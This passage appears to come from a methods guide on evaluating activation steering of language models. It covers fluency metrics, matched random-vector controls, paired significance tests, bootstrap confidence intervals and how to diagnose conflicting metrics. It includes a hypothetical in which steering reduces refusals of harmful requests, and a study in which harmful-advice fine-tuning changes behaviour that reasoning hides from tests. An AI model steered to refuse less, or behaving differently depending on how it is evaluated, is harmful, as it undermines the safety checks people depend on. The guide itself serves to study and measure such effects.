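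The perplexity of generated text measures how poorly a fixed scoring model, such as the unsteered model, predicts the steered model's output. Its main weakness is that repetitive text gets a good score because it is easy to predict. It also penalises successful steering. For example, a model steered towards yoga may mention it in an answer about tax, and the unsteered model assigns that remark a low probability. The score also depends on whether the scoring model sees the prompt. Without the prompt, an irrelevant answer can score as well as a relevant one.

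Next-token entropy falls when the model is stuck in a loop, but also when it confidently gives the right answer. A paper should state which text the entropy was computed on, since entropy on the model's own text depends partly on what the model has already written.

The n-gram entropy uses only the words in the output. If f(g) is the share of n-word sequences in the text that are the sequence g, then

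$$H_n = -\sum_g f(g)\ln f(g)$$

It is highest when every sequence is different, so a string of random words gets the best possible score.

### Five answers to one question

Suppose a researcher asks a steered model for the capital of Australia, then has the unsteered model score the answers without seeing the question. Each of these invented answers has 12 words.

| Answer | Perplexity | Entropy of word pairs |
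|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies between Sydney and Melbourne. | 5.0 | 2.40 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney, which lies on the east coast. | 5.0 | 2.40 |
| Regular yoga can improve your balance and help you sleep at night. | 5.0 | 2.40 |
| Yoga is good yoga is good yoga is good yoga is good. | 2.2 | 1.09 |
| Lamp seven quickly Tuesday of green river shout under paper because spoon. | 10,000 | 2.40 |

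The perplexities are calculated from invented probabilities. Every word in the three fluent answers has a probability of 0.2, and every random word has 0.0001. In the repetitive answer, the first three words have probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.1, and the nine repeated words have 0.9 each. Only three distinct word pairs occur among its 11, and they appear four, four and three times. In the other answers all 11 pairs are different, so each has an entropy of ln 11, or 2.40.

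The repetitive answer has the lowest perplexity. A filter that rejected text with either high perplexity or low n-gram entropy would remove the repetitive answer and the random words, but would keep the false answer and the irrelevant one about yoga. Including the question in the scoring model's context would raise the perplexity of the yoga answer, mostly at its opening words. It might not help detect the false answer, since Sydney is a common mistake.

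N-gram entropy also depends on length. A six-word answer has only five word pairs, so its bigram entropy can't exceed ln 5, or about 1.61. If steering makes answers shorter, n-gram entropy will fall even when nothing repeats, so researchers should compare outputs of equal length.

### n-gram entropy in a comparison of steering methods

In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of steering vector, mainly on Llama 2 7B. Function vectors come from the few attention heads that matter most for a task. In-context vectors come from activation differences between examples with and without the desired behaviour. They measured fluency with generation entropy, a weighted average of the entropies of two-word and three-word sequences.

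| Task and method | Responses with the desired behaviour | Generation entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing toxicity, unsteered | 67% | 3.49 |
| Removing toxicity, function vector | 41% | 3.06 |
| Removing toxicity, in-context vector | 96% | 2.74 |
| Positive sentiment, unsteered | 24% | 3.52 |
| Positive sentiment, function vector | 15% | 3.45 |
| Positive sentiment, in-context vector | 87% | 2.37 |

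The in-context vectors produced some degenerate text, though they look excellent when judged by behaviour alone. One sampled output for the toxicity task contains only line breaks and the label "A:", repeated, and another repeats "However, the law". A toxicity classifier would probably pass both. Brumley and colleagues therefore graded a response only if its generation entropy was above 2.0, and considered a vector only if at least 60% of its responses could be graded.

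This filter excludes collapsed text from the success rates. In the worst case, 40% of responses failed the filter. Counting those as failures would reduce the success rate for toxicity to 58%, below the unsteered model's 67%, and the rate for sentiment to 52%, still well above the unsteered model's 24%. The true figures lie between these and the reported ones. Using a different format for the examples that built the vectors made the text much more fluent but the steering somewhat weaker.

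A response can pass the filter and still be inappropriate. In one sentiment prompt, a customer complains about a car rental company's prices and "clueless staff". The steered model continues with "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!" This is fluent and positive, so it counts as a success, but it contradicts both complaints.

Generation entropy was also almost useless for telling whether a model could do a precise task. On a word-capitalisation task, accuracy was 28.8% without steering, 97.1% with a function vector, and 25.9% or 66.5% with in-context vectors, depending on the example format. Generation entropy stayed between 3.21 and 3.26 throughout.

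Generation entropy was more useful for finding the point at which steering starts to damage fluency. Adding function vectors to two middle layers improved performance on the behavioural tasks by up to 21%, but fluency began to collapse when vectors were added to more than two layers. The strength at which in-context vectors damaged fluency varied widely between tasks, so a strength that is safe for one task may not be for another. Brumley and colleagues didn't compare generation entropy with human ratings, and their cutoff of 2.0 is a judgement about where text becomes too repetitive to grade.

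### Low perplexity on wrong answers

A wrong answer can have almost perfect perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a transformer copying a string of zeros and ones. The proof assumes that the position encoding belongs to a class that includes most of those in current use, and that the model always writes its most probable token.

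The proof starts with a string that the model copies correctly and confidently at any length. Changing one bit of a long enough prompt hardly changes the model's output probabilities, so the model still writes the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. The loss on that bit may be large, but its contribution to the average loss shrinks as the string grows.

For example, suppose the string has 10,000 bits and the model gives each bit of the original a probability of 0.999. Its perplexity on the original is 1.0010. If the model gives the changed bit a probability of 0.001, its perplexity on the changed string is 1.0017, even though it fails to copy that string.

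Veličković and colleagues tested this on a small transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, using a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, their perplexities converged, while the probability of copying the second string collapsed. The results were noisier in Gemma, which sometimes predicted an early end to the string. Copying is an artificial task, but one wrong digit or a missing "not" also has little effect on the perplexity of a long steered answer.

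Perplexity can mislead because it depends on the model's confidence, as well as because it is an average. Veličković and colleagues calculate how much accuracy a more confident model needs to keep the same loss, using two-option questions and assuming equal confidence on every question. At 50% accuracy and 60% confidence, the loss is 0.714. At 80% confidence, the model needs 64.6% accuracy to keep that loss. An intervention that raised accuracy from 50% to 60% and confidence from 60% to 80% would therefore look harmful when judged by loss. Loss can also improve when accuracy falls. If a model went from 90% accuracy and 60% confidence to 77% accuracy and 80% confidence, its loss would be lower.

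They also trained a transformer to detect whether a string contains an odd number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. On strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, lower loss went with higher accuracy (the correlation between the two was −0.94). On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses. Transformers generalise poorly to longer strings on this task, so some of the differences in accuracy may be noise. The model was not steered, but the result is still a reason for caution, because steering can push a model's activations outside the range they had in training, where a link between loss and accuracy may no longer hold.

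### How loss depends on steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out how the loss on fixed text changes with the strength α of a difference-of-means vector. Their theory uses a very simple model and dataset:

- The vocabulary divides into separate concepts, such as lower-case and capital letters, and each context contains tokens from only one concept.
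- Each token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all others.
- The model has no layers. It learns a vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits.
- Training is perfect, so the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data exactly.

Steering this model multiplies the probability of each token z in context c by a factor and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1:

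$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

M(z) is the average log-probability of token z in contexts that show the concept, minus its average in contexts that don't. Tokens typical of the concept have a high M. As the steering strength α increases, the total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve. The probabilities of most individual tokens rise, peak and then fall, because all the probability eventually goes to the tokens with the highest M.

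Near zero strength, the change in average loss is

$$\Delta\bar\ell \approx \tfrac{1}{2}V\alpha^2$$

where V is the variance of M under the model's probabilities, averaged over contexts according to how common they are. As in the earlier derivation for small changes to the logits, perfect training removes the first-order term. The result doesn't need the artificial division into concepts.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. For loss in their model, this follows from the formula. But in a real model a small first-order term may remain, so weak steering in one direction could lower the loss.

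The theory was tested on eleven models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, steered towards 12 concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. Loss on a million tokens of web text consistently formed a U shape around zero steering strength, then levelled off at large strengths. It levelled off because a real transformer normalises the residual stream, so once the steering vector is much larger than everything else, the output depends only on the vector's direction and the model makes the same prediction for every prompt. A loss that has stopped rising may therefore mean that the model's predictions no longer depend on its input at all.

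The S-shaped curve for the concept was less reliable. Some exceptions occurred because the judge model counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as expressions of evil. A stricter judge prompt removed much of that error.

A small rise in loss is weak evidence of how much behaviour has changed, because behaviour changes at first order in α and loss only at second order. Suppose steering gives one word M = 3 and all others M = 0, and that word has a probability of 0.001 at every position before steering.

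| Strength α | Probability of the word at each position | 100-token responses that contain it | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45% | 36% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 86% | 0.016 |

At α = 0.5, the word appears in more than three times as many responses, while perplexity rises by only 0.2%. The loss would rise just as little if the word were an insult, so a small rise doesn't show that the steering is harmless.

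A small rise also doesn't show that the model's capabilities are intact. V is an average over contexts, so it dilutes severe damage to a rare kind of text, just as average loss does. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also measured MMLU while steering towards evil and found that accuracy fell as strength increased. They suggest choosing the strength that produces most of the concept while keeping the rise in loss below a limit. This is a sensible way to narrow the search, but the researcher still has to test the abilities that matter.

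### Controls with the same entropy shift or the same drift

Steering disturbs the model as well as pushing it towards the target, and the disturbance alone may produce the effect. For example, a model may refuse fewer harmful requests because it has started writing nonsense. A matched control tests for this:

1. Steer the model and measure the target behaviour. On the same prompts, measure the average change in next-token entropy or the average KL divergence from the original model.
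2. Choose a change that has nothing to do with the target, such as adding a random vector.
3. Adjust its strength until it causes the same entropy change or the same KL divergence.
4. Compare the target behaviour, and repeat with many random vectors.

A random vector of the same length as the steering vector may change the output much less, so matching length isn't enough to make it a fair control. The simplest control for matching entropy is to change the unsteered model's temperature. Matching KL divergence ensures that the control and the steered model move equally far from the unsteered model's output distribution, but the control may raise entropy where steering lowers it.

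In a hypothetical example, steering cuts refusals from 90% to 40% with a KL divergence of 0.3. If random vectors with the same KL divergence leave refusals at 85%, most of the effect depends on the direction of the steering vector. If they cut refusals to 45%, almost any disturbance of that size would reduce refusals about as much, so the result is poor evidence that the vector represents refusal.

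An effect that disappears when compared with a control matched for entropy is still real, and changing entropy may be how it works. For example, a vector might make stories more varied by raising entropy. A control with the same entropy shift would then produce equally varied stories, and the researcher could get the same benefit by raising the temperature.

The test is most informative for behaviours that damage to the model can easily produce, such as fewer refusals or shorter answers. It is much easier to pass when the target behaviour is specific, such as writing good Hindi, because a random disturbance of any strength is very unlikely to produce it.

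Language is the target in Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), who tried to make Hindi or Spanish the default language of Llama 3 8B. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active on Hindi text than on English text with the same meaning, and that made Hindi tokens more likely. They then pushed those features towards Hindi and away from English within a chosen range of layers. These are the results for Hindi:

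| Intervention | Probability of Hindi tokens minus English tokens | Language-identification score for Hindi | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.55 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Prompt asking for Hindi | −0.23 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Same number of random features | −0.49 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Chosen features, other layers | −0.34 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Full method | +0.30 | 0.81 | −0.01 |

The full method moved the probability difference by 0.85, and the random edits moved it by 0.06, about one-fourteenth as much. Both changed the same number of features, but they were not matched on entropy shift or KL divergence. The size of an edit also depends on how much the edited features differ between Hindi and English text. Random features probably differ little, so the random edits may have failed because they were tiny.

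To change the difference between the Hindi and English probabilities by 0.85, an edit must move at least 0.425 of the total probability from some tokens to others. If both versions of the model see the same preceding text, Pinsker's inequality then puts the KL divergence at 2 × 0.425², or 0.36 nats, at the least, and a control matched on KL divergence would have to reach the same minimum. For the random edits, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.002 nats. Their actual divergence could be higher, but these figures don't show that it came close to 0.36.

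Saha and colleagues limit the KL divergence from the original model when they choose the strength of their edit. This keeps the edited model from diverging too much, but it doesn't ensure that the control diverges by the same amount.

The comparison with other layers is more informative, because edits there use features chosen for Hindi and still have a much weaker effect. This supports the claim that the location of the edit matters. But the evidence as a whole is weak. The figures have no error bars, and the text introducing them says the method "is expected to" improve the scores, which reads more like a plan than a report of results. The prompt is also a surprisingly weak baseline, given that it directly asks for an answer in Hindi.

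Even a large, well-controlled shift in these scores wouldn't show that the Hindi is good. Saha and colleagues point out that a model can produce Hindi tokens with bad grammar or in an unnatural style. They recommend measuring the variety of the vocabulary, the share of text in the correct script and whether the edit preserves the meaning.

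## Running the comparison and deciding when the metrics conflict

A researcher who computes several metrics can usually find one that supports the hoped-for conclusion. This is much harder to do, deliberately or by accident, if the researcher makes most of the choices before seeing the results.

### The procedure

1. Write down the claim and the largest acceptable harm, with a number. An example is "steering makes the model mention yoga and costs no more than 3 points of arithmetic accuracy".
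2. Pick one primary metric for the claim, using the earlier table that matches metrics to questions, and the companion metrics that will check for harm.
3. Fix the prompts, the scoring rule and the decoding settings.
4. Divide the questions and documents into a selection set and a reporting set, and check that the reporting set is large enough to test the limit.
5. Run the original model twice, to see how much the metrics vary when nothing has changed.
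6. On the selection set, run the intervention at several strengths, along with a random intervention of equal size.
7. Save every metric for every example, with one row for each question or document at each setting.
8. Choose a strength from the selection set, run it on the reporting set and report that result.
9. Compare the harm with the limit, allowing for uncertainty, and then investigate any metrics that still disagree.

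Researchers often skip the first step, which is to state in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none included such a threshold. Ten included no number, and the other six included only the measured result.

The third step matters because scoring choices can have larger effects than the intervention. Singh changed only the filter that extracts answers from a model's text, and accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output. In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) tried three prompt templates on MMLU, and accuracy varied by 2 to 10 points between them. The largest change they saw from storing a model's weights in 4 bits was 3.2 points. They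 used only 50 questions per template, so a 10-point difference is five questions, and some of the variation is probably noise.

Running the original model twice shows how many answers change without any intervention. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, repeated an evaluation of Llama 3.1 8B with exactly the same command, and 1.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or the serving software switched 2.4–2.8%. Rounding errors cause this even when the model always picks its most probable token. If 2% of the answers switch after an intervention, the intervention may therefore not be the cause.

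Yang and colleagues create the random intervention by shuffling the labels on their training examples and computing a difference of means as usual, so the vector no longer represents the concept. This vector is short because the averages of two random groups are nearly equal. The researcher should therefore scale it up to the length of the real one or, better, match it on entropy or KL divergence as described earlier.

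The strength that scores best on one sample does so partly by chance, so its score tends to fall on new examples. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the full set of English evaluation prompts, and they concede that this may make their language and training-data tests slightly optimistic. *Voltic* (2026), a paper on models with recurrent memory, uses a simple method to keep the samples separate. It assigns each document to a set using a fixed hash of the document's ID, so the document stays in the same set whenever the experiment is rerun. It reserves 0.25% of documents for choosing settings and another 0.75% for final results.

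### Four steering strengths

In an invented example, a researcher steers a model towards yoga. A judge rates expression of the concept from 0 to 2, the arithmetic test has 200 questions, and the researcher measures loss and entropy on the same fixed text.

| Strength | Target score | Arithmetic accuracy | Loss | Next-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 62% | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 61% | 2.50 | 2.36 |
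| 4 | 1.5 | 55% | 2.56 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 20% | 3.40 | 0.80 |

If the researcher allows up to 0.1 nats of extra loss, the best choice is strength 4, which raises the loss by 0.06. If the researcher instead allows accuracy to fall by up to 3 points, the best choice is strength 2, because strength 4 lowers accuracy by 7 points. Both rules exclude strength 8, which adds only 0.1 to the target score and leaves the model unable to do arithmetic.

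The loss rule suits someone who wants the model to write ordinary prose, such as advertisements for a yoga studio, and doesn't care about its arithmetic. It also suits a researcher who wants to see how strongly a direction can express a concept before the model stops predicting text properly. At strength 4, perplexity has risen about 6%, from 12.2 to 12.9. But loss on fixed text doesn't show whether the model's own writing is readable, so both users still need a fluency rating or a check for repetition.

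The accuracy rule suits a tutoring service that answers arithmetic questions. Average loss on general text is nearly irrelevant to that service because digits make up a tiny share of the text. But the rule protects only arithmetic, so a service that also corrects essays needs a separate limit for essays and should choose the highest strength that satisfies both limits.

A loss limit of 0.05 nats would also have led to strength 2. But nobody could have known beforehand that this limit would protect arithmetic, and it might not do so for a different vector. If an ability matters, it is safer to directly limit how much it can decline.

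Strength 3 is also worth trying. Going from 0 to 2 raises the target score by 0.7 and lowers accuracy by 1 point, while going from 2 to 4 raises the score by 0.6 and lowers accuracy by 6 points, so accuracy starts to fall faster somewhere between 2 and 4. The researcher can look for that point on the selection set and leave the reporting set untouched.

### Testing the drop in accuracy

Accuracy at strength 4 fell from 124 right answers to 110. The per-question records show what happened to each answer:

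| | Right at strength 4 | Wrong at strength 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without steering | 102 | 22 |
| Wrong without steering | 8 | 68 |

Thirty answers changed, although the net loss is only 14. If steering had no overall effect on accuracy, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, and the split would be close to 15 and 15. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even. With b for the answers that turned wrong and c for those that turned right,

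$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(22-8)^2}{30} = 6.5$$

If steering had no overall effect, a value this large would occur about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01, from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom). The test doesn't use the 170 answers that didn't change.

Kübler and colleagues prefer an exact, one-sided version, which treats each changed answer as a fair coin toss. The chance of 22 or more heads in 30 tosses is 0.008. This version is appropriate if the researcher decided beforehand to test only for harm.

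Many evaluation programs print a separate standard error for each accuracy score. Combining these as if the two scores came from different questions gives a standard error of 4.9 points for the difference and a p value of 0.15, so the drop would look like noise. That calculation overstates the uncertainty because hard questions tend to be hard both with and without steering. The paired standard error for N questions is

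$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{b+c}{N} - \left(\frac{b-c}{N}\right)^2\right]}$$

which is 2.7 points here. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.7 to 12.3 points. The drop is very probably real, but the data don't rule out that it is smaller than the 3 points allowed.

This calculation needs the per-question records. Zhuang and colleagues recommend paired tests but couldn't run them on their own results, because they had kept only the totals.

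Strength 2 is harder to judge. Suppose that 9 answers turned wrong and 7 turned right. McNemar's test finds no significant change (statistic 0.25, p = 0.62), but this doesn't show that strength 2 is harmless. The standard error is 2.0 points, so the true drop could be as large as 4.3 points (the one-sided 95% upper bound). The measured drop of 1 point is within the limit of 3, but 200 questions are too few to show that the true drop is also within it.

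Singh gives a formula for how many questions such a check needs. If a share p_d of the answers change, the limit is m and the true drop is δ, then

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,p_d}{(m-\delta)^2}$$

gives an 80% chance of confirming, at the 5% level, that the drop is below m. With 8% of answers changing and a limit of 3 points, the researcher needs about 550 questions if the true drop is zero and about 1,240 if it is 1 point.

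Singh assumes a true difference of zero and applies the formula to a test of whether the difference is smaller than m in either direction. The chance of passing that test is only 60%, because the measured difference can fall too far above or below zero. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula restores the chance to 80% but requires 39% more questions. Singh's published sample sizes are therefore too small for this test, though they are right for a researcher who only wants to rule out a drop of m or more.

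The formula depends on how many answers change, not directly on how hard the test is. For a limit of 2 points, Singh lists 2,164 questions for MMLU but 749 for the harder GPQA, because compression typically changed 14.0% of the answers on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA. Steering may change more answers than compression, so the researcher should estimate p_d on the selection set.

### Resampling documents

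McNemar's test requires right-or-wrong outcomes, so it doesn't apply to loss. Treating every token as a separate observation would also be a mistake. If steering makes a model worse at predicting recipes, it probably affects most of the tokens in a recipe, so 1,000 tokens from one recipe provide much less evidence than 1,000 tokens from different documents.

The usual solution is a paired bootstrap over documents:

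1. Record the total loss and the number of tokens for every document, with and without the intervention.
2. Draw documents at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many as the original one.
3. Compute the average loss with and without the intervention on the drawn documents, and subtract.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

*Objective vs. Search* (2026) uses this method on 47,384 documents to compare models with different tokenisers. Each draw uses the same documents for both models, so a difficult document raises both losses and its effect mostly cancels in the difference.

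Suppose the loss in the yoga case comes from 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each. The average change per document has a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, and the changes for individual tokens vary around their document's average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the overall average is then about 0.020, which is 12 times the 0.0017 obtained by treating all 100,000 tokens as independent. At strength 4, the 95% interval for the rise in loss runs from about 0.02 to 0.10. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.093, so strength 4 narrowly meets the loss limit of 0.1, but no strength above zero clearly meets the accuracy limit.

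Questions that share a passage need the same care, as do repeated answers to one question. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks most questions in six wordings and resamples all six together. Standard errors that allowed for such groups were sometimes more than three times the usual ones in 2024 work by Miller, which Chandrahas (2026) cites in *evalci*, a software library for these tests.

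Resampling documents or questions measures only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test data. A steering vector built from other training examples might behave differently. Singh compared two ways of compressing models to 4 bits, both of which use a small sample of text to set the compressed weights. In five of eight comparisons, drawing a different sample could change which method scored higher. Anyone who claims that one steering method beats another should therefore build each vector several times from different examples.

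### Picking the metric afterwards

Suppose an intervention lowers accuracy by 3 points on each of five independent tests, and each measurement has a standard error of 2.7 points, as in the yoga case. The best of the five results will on average be a gain of about 0.1 points. A researcher who ran all five tests and reported only that one would be reporting a real result, but the reader would conclude that the intervention is harmless.

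Testing many settings also creates false discoveries. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p value by the number of comparisons, the second smallest by one fewer, and so on. The yoga case has three comparisons with the unsteered model. The second smallest p value, for strength 4, rises from 0.011 to 0.021. With four other tests at each strength, there would be 15 comparisons, and the same p value could rise to about 0.15.

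The correction has to cover every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the paper. Chandrahas applied it to all 36 pairwise comparisons in a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, and three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. A paired test might have confirmed more of the gaps, but it wasn't possible because only the overall scores were public. For ablation studies and sweeps with many settings, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) proposes fitting one statistical model to all the scores, which accounts for both the pairing and the groups of related questions.

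Holm's correction can be misleading when the aim is to show that an intervention is safe. It makes it harder for any effect to count as significant, so a researcher could more easily report no significant harm by adding more side-effect tests. Checking that the upper confidence limit of each drop is below its allowed maximum avoids this problem. The intervention then has to pass every test, so adding tests makes approval harder and no correction is needed.

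A metric that looks interesting only after the researcher has seen the results can still be useful if it is then tested on new data. Kaplan fine-tuned models on harmful advice and ran a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score didn't change, but two of the seven behaviours clearly did. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two and reported only the results from the new questions.

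### Finding the cause of a conflict

If two metrics still disagree after allowing for noise, the researcher needs a measurement whose result would differ between the possible causes.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy moved, loss and accuracy did not | A change in confidence | Rescale the original model's logits to give the same entropy, then compute the KL divergence between the two models. If it is near zero, only the scale changed |
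| Loss rose, accuracy did not change | Overconfidence, or damage to text unlike the test | Find the best temperature on separate text and measure the loss again. Any rise that remains is not a matter of scale |
| Loss steady or lower, accuracy fell | Damage to a few important tokens, or answers in the wrong format | Loss on the answer tokens alone, and accuracy under a more flexible scoring rule |
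| Accuracy rose, loss rose | The right answer now beats the listed alternatives, but all of them are less likely | Total probability of the answer options |
| Accuracy steady, KL divergence rose | Gains and losses that cancel, or changes outside the test | Answers that changed in each direction, compared with a rerun of the original model, and KL divergence for each kind of text |
| Target score up, relevance fell | Too much general disturbance, or a concept that crowds out the question | Relevance under random vectors with the same KL divergence. If it falls as much, the disturbance is to blame |
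| Internal measurements moved, answers did not | Reasoning that corrects the answer, or a change that the output doesn't use | The same questions with reasoning switched off |

At strength 4 in the yoga case, entropy fell by 0.50 while loss rose by only 0.06. Loss was 0.10 above entropy without steering and is now 0.66 above it, so the model has become much too confident, and a higher temperature would lower its loss. But overconfidence can't explain the lost answers if the model always writes its most probable token. The quickest next step is to read the 22 answers that turned wrong. If most contain the right number followed by a remark about breathing, a flexible scoring rule will recover them. If the numbers are wrong, steering has damaged the calculation.

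When loss and accuracy both fall, the loss on the answer tokens is especially informative. *SemanticFold* (2026) compresses the sequence of internal vectors in Qwen3-1.7B. At one setting, perplexity fell from 14.6 to 12.8 while accuracy fell from 41.0% to 29.7%, so the model would have passed any limit on extra loss. The accuracy figures are noisy, though: at a milder setting, accuracy fell by 5.3 points, with a confidence interval from a 15.3-point drop to a 4.3-point gain. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) measures how much of a perplexity difference between two prompts comes from the few words that ought to cause it. The same calculation works for one prompt before and after an intervention.

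When accuracy holds steady and KL divergence rises, the number of changed answers alone doesn't show that the model got worse. Kübler and colleagues tested two 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions. In one version, 9.0% of the answers switched between right and wrong, and accuracy fell by 0.79 points, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.00002). In the other, 8.7% switched and accuracy didn't fall. Someone who needs the model to behave exactly as before should still set a limit on changed answers in advance.

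Kaplan found an example of the last pattern in the table after fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice. As the share of harmful advice in the training data grew, measurements of the model's activations changed steadily. With reasoning on, its answers matched those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers also changed steadily. Even filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text seemed to hide some of the change, so the content of the reasoning can't fully explain the difference. A user who turns reasoning off to save money would get behaviour that the original test didn't measure, so any limit on harm has to hold under both settings.
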